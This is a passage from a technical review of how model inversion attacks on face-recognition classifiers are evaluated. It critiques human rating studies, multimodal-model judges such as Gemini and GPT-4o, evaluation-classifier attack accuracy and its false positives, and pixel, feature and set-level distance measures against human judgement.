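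Four raters who each said yes at random 70% of the time, close to the crowd workers' rate, would tie on 26% of the images. The four raters in this comparison evidently said yes less often. Random raters would have to say yes about 41% of the time to match the balance of 62 acceptances to 153 rejections, and they would then tie on 35% of the images. The real raters did better than chance, but their tie rate of 28% was only about a fifth lower.

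Requiring three out of four raters to agree doesn't filter out much noise either. Raters answering at random with the same balance of answers would reach that level of agreement on 65% of the images, compared with 72% for the real raters. So some of the 215 "correct" answers are probably due to chance, and some of Gemini's apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes. The 85 hardest images don't count toward Gemini's score, which may make Gemini look more reliable than it is.

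The four raters also seem to have been much stricter than the crowd. They must have said yes to between 30% and 48% of the questions, depending on how the votes split within the majorities, compared with the crowd's 67.50%. The comparison is rough because they judged a mixture of ten setups rather than the ResNet-18 setup alone. But several attacks in the mixture do better than this one by Gemini's count, so the choice of images is harder to blame for the low rate. If two groups of people can differ this much, agreement with "human judgement" depends on which people a researcher asks.

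#### Correcting Gemini's count

Gemini's error rates can go into the same formula as the crowd's. With $y = 0.2837$, $h = 0.9516$ and $d = 0.2288$,

$$t = \frac{0.2837 - 0.2288}{0.9516 - 0.2288} \approx 0.08$$

On this estimate, a majority of people would accept only about 8% of the reconstructions, and most of Gemini's acceptances would be mistakes. But the 8% figure is very sensitive to $d$, the rate of wrong acceptances. Because $d$ was estimated from only 153 rejected images, its true value could easily be anywhere from 17% to 30%. At 17% the corrected share is about 15%, and at 30% it falls below zero.

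The supplement also gives 15.13% for what seems to be the same error. That figure comes from a comparison in which the evaluation classifier wrongly accepted 43.70% of the images people had rejected. Both percentages fit a set of 119 rejected images, of which Gemini accepted 18 and the classifier 52, so the comparison probably used a different set from the one with 153 rejections. The supplement doesn't explain how the two sets are related. With samples this small, chance alone could account for the difference between 22.88% and 15.13%. But using the lower figure roughly doubles the corrected share, to 17%, and using Gemini's error rates on real photographs raises it to 27%.

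A worse problem is that the correction can give negative shares, which are impossible. When Ho and colleagues attacked the same kind of target model with a generator trained on the MetFaces portraits, Gemini accepted 1.56% of the reconstructions, and the formula gives a share of about −29%. Gemini can't have wrongly accepted 22.88% of those images if it accepted only 1.56% in total. The formula also gives negative shares for three of the defended target models, where Gemini accepted between 10.54% and 19.46%.

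So Gemini's rate of wrong acceptances must vary between setups. A face with the target's age, hair and general build is much harder to reject than a generic face that looks painted, and an attack that works fairly well will produce many of these harder cases. The pooled 22.88% averages over ten setups with different mixtures of easy and difficult failures, so it isn't a safe estimate for any single setup. In the ResNet-18 setup, the true rate might be lower than 22.88%, which would make 28.37% nearly right, or it might be high enough to account for almost every acceptance.

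If Gemini accepts about 95% of the images that people would accept in this setup, as it did in the pooled comparison, then people would still accept at most 30% of the reconstructions, even if Gemini never wrongly accepted one. For the crowd's 67.50% to be the true share, Gemini would have to miss more than half of the true likenesses. Nothing in the comparison with people suggests that it misses so many, but at most 30 of the 300 images compared came from the ResNet-18 setup.

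Gemini accepts only 4.41% of real strangers but 22.88% of reconstructions that people reject. Ho and colleagues take a similar gap in an evaluation classifier as evidence of adversarial features, which are patterns that change a network's answer without making the image look like the person to people. Gemini's gap is much smaller, and it was trained on different data for a different purpose, so such patterns should affect it less. A simpler explanation is that the strangers were random people, many of them of a different age or sex from the target, whereas failed reconstructions often match the target in both. Testing Gemini on real strangers who resemble the target would help distinguish the two explanations.

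### A language model that ranks

Wen and colleagues also replace human raters with a multimodal model, but they ask it to rank reconstructions. To compare training-set sizes, they had GPT-4o choose which of six reconstructions looked most like each of 1,000 CelebA photographs. The six came from models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 images, and GPT-4o made each choice five times.

If GPT-4o had chosen at random, each training set size would have won for about 167 of the 1,000 targets. With PLGMI, an attack that trains its generator with labels from the target model, the smallest training set won for 325 and the largest for 68. Two other attacks gave similar results. However, GPT-4o gave the same answer all five times for only 205 of the targets attacked with PLGMI. Random choice would have produced about one such case, so the answers did depend on the images, but for most targets the differences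 between images must have been small enough that the answer changed between repeats.

Five answers from one model are worth less than answers from five people. If GPT-4o is biased toward smooth skin, or toward whichever picture comes first, the same bias will affect all five answers. Shuffling the pictures between repeats would correct for the order bias but not for the bias toward smooth skin. Wen and colleagues also report results from two other models, InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7, on a version of PLGMI in which the target model had some earlier training on other people. The smallest training set won most often with all three judges: 531 times with InternVL, 479 with Claude and 484 with GPT-4o. Their results differed more for the sizes in between. The set of 5,000 images won for 186 targets according to GPT-4o but for only 41 according to Claude.

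The overall trend also had an exception when the target model was a Swin transformer, a different kind of network. There, the smallest set won for 101 targets and the set of 2,000 images won for 435. Wen and colleagues still count this as support for the general pattern because the largest sets did worst, but it doesn't fit the simpler claim that less data always means more leakage.

GPT-4o was far more decisive when the differences were obvious. Wen and colleagues compared reconstructions from target models with and without the earlier training, and GPT-4o chose the ones with it for at least 983 of the 1,000 targets at every training size. Those reconstructions also had finer detail and less blur, so GPT-4o may partly have been choosing the better picture. Image quality can't fully explain the results for training size, though, because Wen and colleagues report that the smallest training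 sets produced faces that were blurrier around the eyes and cheeks, and GPT-4o still chose them.

Like the human studies that ask which picture is closer, these results only give a ranking. GPT-4o could not answer that none of the six looked like the person. The ranking can support the claim that one model leaks more than another, provided the judge isn't just responding to image quality, but a researcher can't work out from 325 wins how many people's faces leaked. Wen and colleagues justify choosing GPT-4o partly by its training on human feedback. Such training makes a model's answers more agreeable to people, but it isn't obvious that it makes the model better at telling two fifty-year-old women apart.

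### What a sound rating study needs

A good study would mix reconstructions with decoys and with real photographs of the target that are not among the reference pictures. The decoys should be the kind a fair grid needs. For Ines, these might be reconstructions of two other dark-haired women in their fifties from the same firm. The real photographs give a rough ceiling for the acceptance rate, since raters who accept only 80% of them can't be expected to accept every good reconstruction. Raters should not know which kind of image they are looking at or how many of each there are.

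Researchers should collect several answers for each image and publish all of them, including ties. If four people split evenly on a face, that split is a result, and a study that drops such images describes only the easy cases. It also helps to ask raters afterwards whether they already knew the target, and to report the answers of those who did separately, because the two groups correspond to different risks. Someone who knows the target might recognise them in a leaked image, while a stranger would have to match the image against photographs.

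A multimodal model should judge the same images, including the decoys, under several wordings of the question. Its error rates would then apply to the setup being evaluated and need not be taken from a pool of ten. This would add very little to the cost. At the price Ho and colleagues paid for Gemini, one decoy for each of the 4,240 FaceScrub questions would have cost about $1.22.

The number of target people matters more than the number of images, because 50 reconstructions of one person tend to succeed or fail together. With one reconstruction and one decoy for each of 300 people, a study could measure the difference between the two yes-rates to within about eight percentage points. If the crowd workers had accepted 60% of the decoys and 67.50% of the reconstructions, even a study of that size could barely have distinguished the two rates.

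## Scoring by a second classifier, and its false positives

Most papers on model inversion base their main result on attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigns to the target person. Calculating it takes very little computation, even for thousands of images. But in many experiments the classifier accepts most of the images that Gemini rejects, and in at least one it may reject good likenesses.

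### Why researchers need a second classifier

The target model's scores are a poor test of the reconstructions because the attack has already optimised the images to score well on that model. The target model's outputs guide every stage of Struppek and colleagues' attack, as *Confidently Wrong* points out, so a high final score shows only that the search worked.

Chen and colleagues found a clear example when they trained a target model on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only images of 5 to 9. When the older attack from *The Secret Revealer* targeted the class "0", it tended to generate sixes. The target model, which had not been trained on sixes, classified them as zeros, presumably because of the round loop. An evaluation classifier trained on all ten digits did not, and the older attack's accuracy over the whole experiment was only 8%. Chen and colleagues' own attack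 reached 68% with the same images of 5 to 9.

The evaluation classifier detected the mistake because it had learned to recognize sixes. Evaluation classifiers for faces usually have labels only for the people in the private training set. Chen and colleagues took a network trained on a large public collection of faces and fine-tuned it on the target model's training photographs of 1,000 people.

### How attack accuracy works

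1. The experimenter, who has the private photographs, trains a classifier on them with a different architecture from the target model's. Work at high resolution mostly uses Inception-v3, a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small patches of the image.
2. The experimenter tests the classifier on photographs held back from training. The Inception-v3 classifiers of Smith and colleagues got 96.9% right on FaceScrub and 91.2% on CelebA.
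3. The attack produces a fixed number of reconstructions for each target person. Chen and colleagues used five.
4. The classifier scores each reconstruction for every person in the private training set. If the target person gets the highest score, the reconstruction counts as a success.

For $N$ reconstructions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with target classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[ \arg\max_{k} P_E(k \mid x_i) = y_i \Big]$$

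where $P_E(k \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the evaluation classifier $E$ gives to person $k$, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula has no minimum score, so an image counts as a success even if the classifier gives Ines only 4%, as long as each of the other 299 employees gets less. Many papers also report top-5 accuracy, which only requires the target person's score to be among the five highest. For one of Chen and colleagues' target models, the attack accuracy was 72% and the top-5 accuracy was 92%.

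Chen and colleagues require the evaluation classifier to be accurate because they use it as "a proxy for a human observer". But its 96.9% accuracy was measured on new photographs of people in its training data, so one of its labels is always correct. A failed reconstruction usually shows someone who isn't in the private training set, and the test doesn't measure how the classifier labels such a face.

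### What the false positive rate counts

Ho and colleagues checked the evaluation classifier against Gemini's verdicts. In the ResNet-18 setup from the previous section, the classifier had a false positive rate of 90.09%. It's easy to read this as meaning that 90% of the attack's apparent successes were false. In fact it means that the classifier accepted 90.09% of the images that Gemini had rejected. Gemini rejected 71.63% of all the images, so the false positives make up

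$$0.7163 \times 0.9009 \approx 0.65$$

or about 65% of all reconstructions.

The difference matters when comparing setups, and the table below adds three more. PLGMI trains its generator with labels from the target model. IF-GMI extends Struppek and colleagues' attack by also adjusting the generator's intermediate features. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Setup | Reference judge | Classifier accepts | Reference accepts | False positive rate | False positives among all images | False positives among the classifier's acceptances |
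|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FFHQ generator | Gemini | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% | 65% | 71% |
| ResNet-18, FFHQ generator | crowd workers | 91.39% | 67.50% | 89.04% | 29% | 32% |
| PLGMI on VGG16, CelebA generator | Gemini | 98.73% | about 74% | 99.49% | 26% | 26% |
| IF-GMI on ResNet-18, MetFaces generator | Gemini | 72.50% | 1.57% | 72.24% | 71% | 98% |

PLGMI has the highest false positive rate in the table, 99.49%, but Gemini also labels about three quarters of its apparent successes as successes. IF-GMI with the MetFaces generator has the lowest rate, and Gemini labels nearly all of its apparent successes as failures. The last column is the one to use for judging how far to trust a published attack accuracy.

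The false positive rate also depends heavily on how many images each judge accepts overall. In the ResNet-18 setup, the classifier accepted about 3,875 of the 4,240 images, and Gemini accepted about 1,203. Even if the classifier had accepted every image that Gemini accepted, it would still have accepted about 2,672 of the 3,037 that Gemini rejected, or 88%. The rate therefore had to fall between 88% and 100%, whichever individual images the two judges agreed on.

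### Two nearly independent verdicts

The evaluation classifier accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that Gemini also accepted an image. Gemini accepted 28.4% of all the images and 29.4% of those that the classifier accepted. The classifier's rejections are slightly more informative, since Gemini accepted about 18% of the images that the classifier rejected.

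The two verdicts are even less related for PLGMI. The classifier rejected only about 19 of 1,500 images, and Gemini had accepted about 17 of those. If the verdicts were independent, we would expect Gemini to have accepted about 14.

The similar acceptance rates may mean that the classifier can't tell good reconstructions from bad ones, or that the reference labels are too noisy to show that it can. If Gemini's answers were partly random, even a perfect classifier would seem to accept both groups at similar rates.

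There are good reasons to doubt the labels. In the IF-GMI setup with the MetFaces generator, Gemini accepted 1.57% of the images, while crowd workers in an earlier study by the same group accepted 62.14%. At least one of these judges must have been badly wrong. The classifier's false positive rate was also lower against the small set of human judgments from the previous section, at 43.70%, than against Gemini, where it averages about 76% over the 21 undefended face setups for which Ho and colleagues report repeated runs. The two figures may cover different mixtures of attacks, though, and the small set may leave out disputed images, which are the hardest to judge.

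But noisy labels can't fully explain the classifier's false positives in the ResNet-18 setup. It rejected only about 365 of the 4,240 images, so it could have caught half of the failed reconstructions only if there were at most 730 of them. At least 83% of the images would then have to be good likenesses, but the crowd workers accepted only 67.50%, and they were probably too generous. If their total is right, the classifier accepted at least 73% of the failures, whichever images those were.

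The classifier is somewhat better at separating the images Gemini accepted from those it rejected when it accepts fewer images overall. Against one defended target model, it accepted 42.52% of all images, including 56.39% of those Gemini accepted and 39.39% of those Gemini rejected. An experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of objects and animals, had a similar gap, 76.11% against 57.73%. The classifier's decisions therefore probably reflect some of the likeness that Gemini detects, but when it accepts more than 90% of the images, the rates for the two groups have little room to differ.

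### Type I adversarial examples

In Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation*, the earlier study with crowd workers, the proposed explanation for the false positives comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs made to cause a model to give the wrong answer. In the familiar kind, known as Type II, someone changes a picture so slightly that people don't notice, and the model's answer changes. A Type I example has the opposite effect. The picture changes so much that a person sees something else, but the model's answer stays the same. If $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the model, a Type I example satisfies

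$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{human}}(x') \neq f_{\text{human}}(x)$$

One way to make such an example is to hold the model fixed and adjust an image until the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. A model inversion attack works in much the same way. If the attack on Ines's class produces an image of a woman whom none of Ines's colleagues recognise, but the door-entry classifier labels it as Ines, the image fits the definition.

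The evaluation classifier will make the same mistake only if the effect transfers from one network to another. This is plausible because both networks learned the same labels from the same photographs. Torp and colleagues describe "non-robust" features, which help a classifier on new images as well as training images but are invisible to people and easy to disturb. If a faint texture is more common in photographs of one celebrity, both networks could learn to use it. An attack that adds the texture to a stranger's face would then raise that celebrity's score on both networks.

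However, a Type I example is any image that a model accepts and a person rejects, whether or not texture or another hidden pattern caused the error. The six that passed for a zero also fits, although its visible loop probably caused the mistake. Calling the false positives Type I examples therefore doesn't explain them. The evaluation classifier may be responding to patterns that people can't see, or to a visible but incomplete likeness, such as the right eyebrows and hair on the wrong face.

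### The natural-face control

Ho and colleagues tried to answer this with a control experiment. They took random FFHQ faces, none showing anyone in FaceScrub, and labeled each with the name of a randomly chosen FaceScrub celebrity. The evaluation classifier's prediction matched the random name for 0.94% of these faces, whereas it matched the target's name for 90.09% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. They concluded that the reconstructions carry adversarial features that the natural faces lack.

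A low rate for the random faces was almost guaranteed. The classifier gives each face one of 530 names, so a name drawn evenly at random should match the classifier's answer about once in 530 tries, or 0.19% of the time, even if the classifier is useless. The reported 0.94% is higher, perhaps because the names weren't spread evenly, but it's still close to zero. The classifier also labelled every stranger as some celebrity, but the experiment counted this as a mistake only if that celebrity's name was the one drawn at random.

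The control also can't show whether the attack raises the score through hidden patterns, visible likeness or both. Pushing images towards the target person could add either, and the random faces have neither because they were not pushed towards anyone. The gap between 0.94% and 90.09% therefore shows only that the attack affects the evaluation classifier's results.

A better control would use natural faces that partly resemble the target. If an experimenter ran all 70,000 FFHQ photographs through the target model, it would assign an average of 132 strangers to each FaceScrub celebrity. The experimenter could show the highest-scoring strangers for each celebrity to both people and the evaluation classifier, then measure how many of the photographs that people reject are accepted by the classifier. Because these photographs contain no patterns added by an attack, an acceptance rate of 80% or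 90% would mean that partial likeness is enough to explain most of the false positives, while a rate of 20% would mean that the optimisation must be adding something else.

A second test could blur or compress both the reconstructions and real photographs of the target people to remove fine detail. If the classifier then rejected many more reconstructions but still recognised the photographs, it had probably been relying on fine patterns. Struppek and colleagues' attack may already exclude some of the most fragile patterns, since it keeps only images that still score well after random cropping.

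### Other evidence on hidden patterns

The study with crowd workers also tested a different evaluation classifier, MaxViT, a transformer-based network that can relate distant parts of an image more directly than Inception-v3 can. When the target model was a ResNet-18, which is convolutional like Inception-v3, Inception-v3 accepted 91.39% of the reconstructions and MaxViT accepted 79.36%. When the target model was also a MaxViT, Inception-v3 accepted 79.48% and MaxViT accepted about 90%.

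Each evaluation classifier gives higher scores to images from a similar target model, which is better evidence for transfer than the control with random faces. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the scores depended only on how much a face looked like the target person. But it could also arise because networks of the same type rely on the same visible features. One type might rely more on eyebrows, for example, and the other on the outline of the face.

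Other results are harder to explain by hidden patterns. BREP-MI is a label-only attack, so it can't follow gradients to build up a faint texture pixel by pixel, although it can still find errors by querying the model repeatedly. In an experiment on CelebA, the evaluation classifier accepted 79.01% of the BREP-MI images that Gemini rejected and 81.65% of those that Gemini accepted. The two verdicts were again nearly independent, even though the attack had much less opportunity to insert fine patterns.

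Torp and colleagues also developed a training method, AT-AT, that makes a network rely on non-robust features as much as possible. If such features easily made the evaluation classifier accept false reconstructions, an attack on an AT-AT model should have a high attack accuracy. Smith and colleagues ran Struppek and colleagues' attack on one and got an attack accuracy of 5.8%. The accuracy may be low because the attack can only make changes that the generator can produce, and the generator can't produce the patterns this model uses. But then the same limit should apply to attacks on ordinary models, at least for patterns of that kind.

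### Replacing the evaluation classifier

In the same study, Ho, Koh and colleagues tested three replacements for the standard evaluation classifier in the ResNet-18 setup. The first was MaxViT, and the second was an Inception-v3 with adversarial training, which trains the network to classify photographs correctly after they have been altered slightly to confuse it. This makes the network less likely to rely on features that a tiny change can destroy. The third was an ensemble of three evaluation classifiers, on the theory that an image is less likely to fool several networks than one.

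| Evaluation classifier | All images accepted | Accepted among those the crowd accepted | Accepted among those the crowd rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception-v3 | 91.39% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| MaxViT | 79.36% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 68.35% | 70.9% | 63.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 75.59% | 77.5% | 71.7% |

The middle figures in the last two rows are calculated from the other reported rates. All three replacements reduce the false positive rate, but mostly by accepting fewer images of every kind. The gap between the last two columns grows from 3.5 percentage points to about 8 for MaxViT and the adversarially trained network, and to about 6 for the ensemble. The crowd's unreliable labels may again partly explain the small gaps.

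The adversarially trained network accepted 68.35% of the images and the crowd accepted 67.50%, but they disagreed on about 40% of the images. Two judges accepting images at random at those rates would disagree on 44%. An evaluation classifier chosen because its total matches the human total could therefore misjudge a large number of individual faces.

Another option is to train the evaluation classifier on photographs the target model wasn't trained on. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) proposes this, along with a different architecture for the evaluation model. FaceScrub has enough pictures per person to try such a split, with each celebrity's photographs divided evenly between the two models. The models then couldn't both learn accidental details of the same pictures, although they could still both learn patterns common to the whole collection.

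The second classifier has no "none of these" option. A face verification network can reject a reconstruction, because it compares two images and accepts them as a match only if they're similar enough. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses two such networks to score template inversion, a related attack that rebuilds a face from its embedding. Both must be different from the network under attack, and their acceptance thresholds come from separate validation data. A threshold that works for real photographs may still be too lenient or too strict for generated ones.

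### When the standard classifier may miss a likeness

Smith and colleagues found that the standard evaluation classifier can also give reconstructions much lower scores than an alternative classifier does. They trained a second Inception-v3 adversarially, allowing changes about four times as large as those in the crowd study. They then ran both networks on the same reconstructions from attacks on ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub.

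| Target model | Standard evaluation classifier | Adversarially trained evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The adversarially trained classifier is slightly less accurate on real photographs (93.3% against 96.9%), so better face recognition in general doesn't explain its higher score in the bottom row. The pattern also appears with another attack, IF-GMI, where the score for the adversarially trained target rose from 67.7% to 97.5% and the score for the ordinary one fell from 97.6% to 75.4%.

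Smith and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a target model rely more on visible facial structure. In their account, the attack recovers this structure, but the standard classifier partly misses it and so understates how much the model leaks. The drop in the top row is also consistent with the standard classifier crediting ordinary reconstructions for features that people can't see.

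But the table has the same crossover as the comparison between Inception-v3 and MaxViT. Each evaluation classifier gives the higher score to images from the target model that was trained more like itself. The adversarially trained target and evaluation classifier even used the same maximum size of change during training. Similarities between the target and the evaluation classifier could therefore inflate the 90.1%, just as they could inflate the 82.3%. On CelebA the crossover is incomplete. Using the adversarially trained classifier raised the score for an adversarially trained target from 26.6% to 73.4%, but it also slightly raised the score for the ordinary target, from 45.9% to 51.8%.

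Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as the truth, and they also used FaceNet, a separate face recognition network, to measure how far the reconstructions were from the target people's photographs. Among the 13 target models they attacked on FaceScrub, the adversarially trained one in the table had the fourth-closest reconstructions by this measure. It ranked seventh under the standard classifier and second under the adversarially trained classifier. A model with milder adversarial training had the closest reconstructions but ranked third under the standard classifier.

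FaceNet therefore somewhat supports the claim that the standard classifier underrates these models, but not a difference as large as the one between 46.3% and 90.1%. By its measure, the reconstructions from the ordinary target were slightly closer to the real photographs than those from the adversarially trained target in the table (0.806 against 0.849). Human ratings of the same saved images, with decoys, would help show which of the two classifiers better matches what people see.

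## Distance measures, and whether a particular training photograph was recovered

A distance measure quantifies how far a reconstruction is from the target person's real photographs. It needs no human raters and gives the same result every time. But two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders, because some compare pixels, some compare vectors that a network computes from the images, and one compares whole collections without pairing individual images.

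### Pixel measures

The simplest is mean squared error (MSE). For a photograph $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, each with $n$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white),

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Papers often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

An error of 0.1 gives 10 dB and an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB, so a higher PSNR means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results:

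$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable when a window is nearly uniform. Identical images score 1.

All three measures compare each pixel with the pixel in the same position, so they penalise a picture that is correct but slightly out of place. Suppose a strip of Ines's fringe alternates between dark pixels at 0.2 and light ones at 0.8. One reconstruction copies the strip perfectly but one pixel too far to the left, so every dark pixel lands on a light one. Another has no strands, only an even grey of 0.5, as a blurred average face would.

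| Reconstruction of the strip | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, shifted by one pixel | 0.36 | 4.4 dB | −0.99 |
| Even grey | 0.09 | 10.5 dB | 0.01 |

The grey strip scores better on every measure, although it contains none of the detail. The example is extreme, because a one-pixel shift would hardly matter on a smooth cheek, but averages score well on mean squared error in general. Suppose each pixel varies around its average with variance $v$, independently from one photograph of Ines to the next. Her average face then has an expected error of $v$ against any one photograph, while another real photograph of her has an expected error of $2v$, so the blurred average scores 3 dB better.

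Something similar seems to happen with real attacks. Wen and colleagues ran DeepDream, an attack that works directly on pixels and penalises large variations between them, against a classifier trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. They describe its results on faces as poor. Yet it scored higher than PLGMI, which produced clear faces, on both PSNR (14.0 dB against 11.5 dB) and SSIM (0.35 against 0.16).

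A shared background can also improve the score. If a white wall fills 60% of Ines's badge picture and the reconstruction has the same wall, an error of 0.10 on the rest becomes 0.04 overall, a 4 dB gain unrelated to her face. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) warns of the same problem with SSIM and recommends adding a re-identification test. *LightSplit* (2026), a study of a defence for models split between two computers, also reports scores for the foreground alone when black backgrounds dominate the images.

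### Distances between feature vectors

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, patch by patch. Because the network summarises each image before the comparison, small shifts affect LPIPS less than they affect pixel measures. Lower values mean a closer match.

Model inversion papers more often use a single vector for the whole image, taken from the layer just before the evaluation classifier's output. Let $\phi(x)$ be this vector for a reconstruction $x$, and let $P_y$ be the set of private photographs of the target person. Researchers can measure the distance to the nearest photograph or to the average of all of them:

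$$d_{\text{near}} = \min_{p \in P_y} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(p) \rVert_2, \qquad d_{\text{avg}} = \Big\lVert \phi(x) - \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p \in P_y}\phi(p) \Big\rVert_2$$

The distance to the nearest training picture and the distance to the average favor different reconstructions. If Ines smiles broadly in half her pictures and frowns in the rest, an exact copy of a smiling picture has a nearest distance of zero but differs from the average. A reconstruction with a half-smile she never wore could match the average exactly. Chen and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use the nearest distance.

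The distance to the nearest training photograph depends on which network computes the vectors and on how many photographs are compared. At 224 × 224 pixels, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues measures this distance with both the evaluation classifier and FaceNet. C2FMI, in the table below, is an attack that has access only to the target model's confidence scores.

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Distance, evaluation classifier | Distance, FaceNet | Fréchet Inception Distance |
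|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer* | 7.3% | 134.6 | 1.328 | 119.8 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 91.3% | 167.5 | 0.774 | 46.2 |
| PLGMI | 92.6% | 135.6 | 0.730 | 117.9 |
| C2FMI | 41.4% | 439.7 | 1.592 | 47.3 |

Measured with the evaluation classifier's features, images from the attack that fails 93% of the time are closer to the real photographs than images from the attack that succeeds 91% of the time. Measured with FaceNet's features, the more successful attack's images are closer by a wide margin. Across all twelve attacks in that comparison, the evaluation classifier's distance varies mainly with the type of generator. It is between 168 and 440 for the five attacks that use StyleGAN, a family of generators that make large, realistic pictures, and between 127 and 147 for the other seven.

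This may be because the distance depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. Suppose a photograph of Ines has a vector of length 10. A reconstruction whose vector points the same way but has length 25 is 15 units away, while one with length 3 in an unrelated (perpendicular) direction is 10.4 units away. An attack that pushes confidence very high may lengthen the vector and so score worse on this measure, even if the reconstruction has the right features.

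Face recognition networks such as FaceNet normally scale every vector to length 1, so only the direction counts. If $\theta$ is the angle between two such vectors, the distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, which is 0 for identical directions and 1.41 for unrelated ones. An average of 1.592 to the *nearest* photograph would be strange, because it is larger than the distance between unrelated vectors, so the benchmark may report squared distances. Comparing such numbers across papers, or applying a threshold for declaring a match, requires knowing whether the distances are squared.

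### Comparing whole sets of images

The last column of the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It takes feature vectors from Inception-v3, trained on ordinary photographs of objects, and summarises each set of images by the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of its vectors. For the private set and the reconstructions (marked with a hat),

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + \hat{C} - 2(C\hat{C})^{1/2}\big)$$

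The first term is small if the two sets look alike on average, and the second is small if they vary in similar ways. The formula doesn't use the labels, so if an attack swapped all its reconstructions of Ines with those of her colleague Boris, the FID for the whole set would stay the same, although every picture labeled Ines or Boris would show the wrong person.

C2FMI has nearly the best FID in the table but the largest FaceNet distance, while PLGMI has the smallest FaceNet distance but nearly the worst FID. A low FID therefore shows that the images are realistic and varied in the same way as the private set, but it is weak evidence that each image resembles its target.

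FID can be misleading even about realism when all the images are poor. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, some DeepInversion results hardly looked like faces, while another attack, Inv-Alignment, produced images that clearly did. DeepInversion still had the better (lower) FID, 235 against 358.

Chen and colleagues calculate FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier has accepted, to find out how much detail the successes contain. This ties the score to the target people again, but it also means that the scores for two attacks can be based on different numbers of images. Against one target model, the classifier accepted 72% of the images from their own attack and 21% from the older one, and the accepted images had FIDs of 23.7 and 52.5 respectively. FID estimates tend to be higher for smaller sets, so some of that gap may come from the number of images.

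### Checking the measures against people

*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the first systematic test of these measures against human judgement. The test used gradient inversion, a different kind of attack. In some forms of shared training, participants keep their photographs and send only gradients, the adjustments that the photographs imply for the model's weights. An attacker who intercepts the gradients searches for an image that would produce the same ones. Each reconstruction therefore has one known original, unlike in a model inversion attack.

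The attacks targeted 14 classifiers for each of five datasets, combining two network designs with seven training recipes, including two defences. People labelled 22,400 reconstructions from the main attack. Each image received five labels, and the majority decided. For object photographs, annotators chose from a list of up to 20 categories. For CelebA faces, they saw the original beside the reconstruction and answered whether both showed the same person. Some mismatched pairs were mixed in.

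Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once using people's judgments and once using each measure. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking from people's judgments and the ranking from each measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small object pictures) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
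| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

They conclude that the standard measures correlate only weakly with human judgement. That is true of FID on faces and of nearly every measure on dogs, but PSNR's correlation of 0.75 on CelebA isn't weak. Still, no standard measure is dependable across datasets. FID, for example, is the best of them on CIFAR-100 and the worst on CelebA. The published correlations are absolute values, so the 0.15 could even have the wrong sign.

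#### A measure learned from human labels

The last column is their own measure, SemSim. It comes from a network trained on triplets, each with an original $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people recognised and a reconstruction $x^-$ that they did not. Training minimises

$$\max\{\,d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + 1,\; 0\,\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the network's vectors. The loss reaches zero once the unrecognisable reconstruction is at least one unit further from the original than the recognisable one. For each row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained SemSim on the other four datasets. They also ran three more gradient attacks on CIFAR-100, and SemSim, trained only on the main attack, still correlated with human rankings at 0.84 to 0.89.

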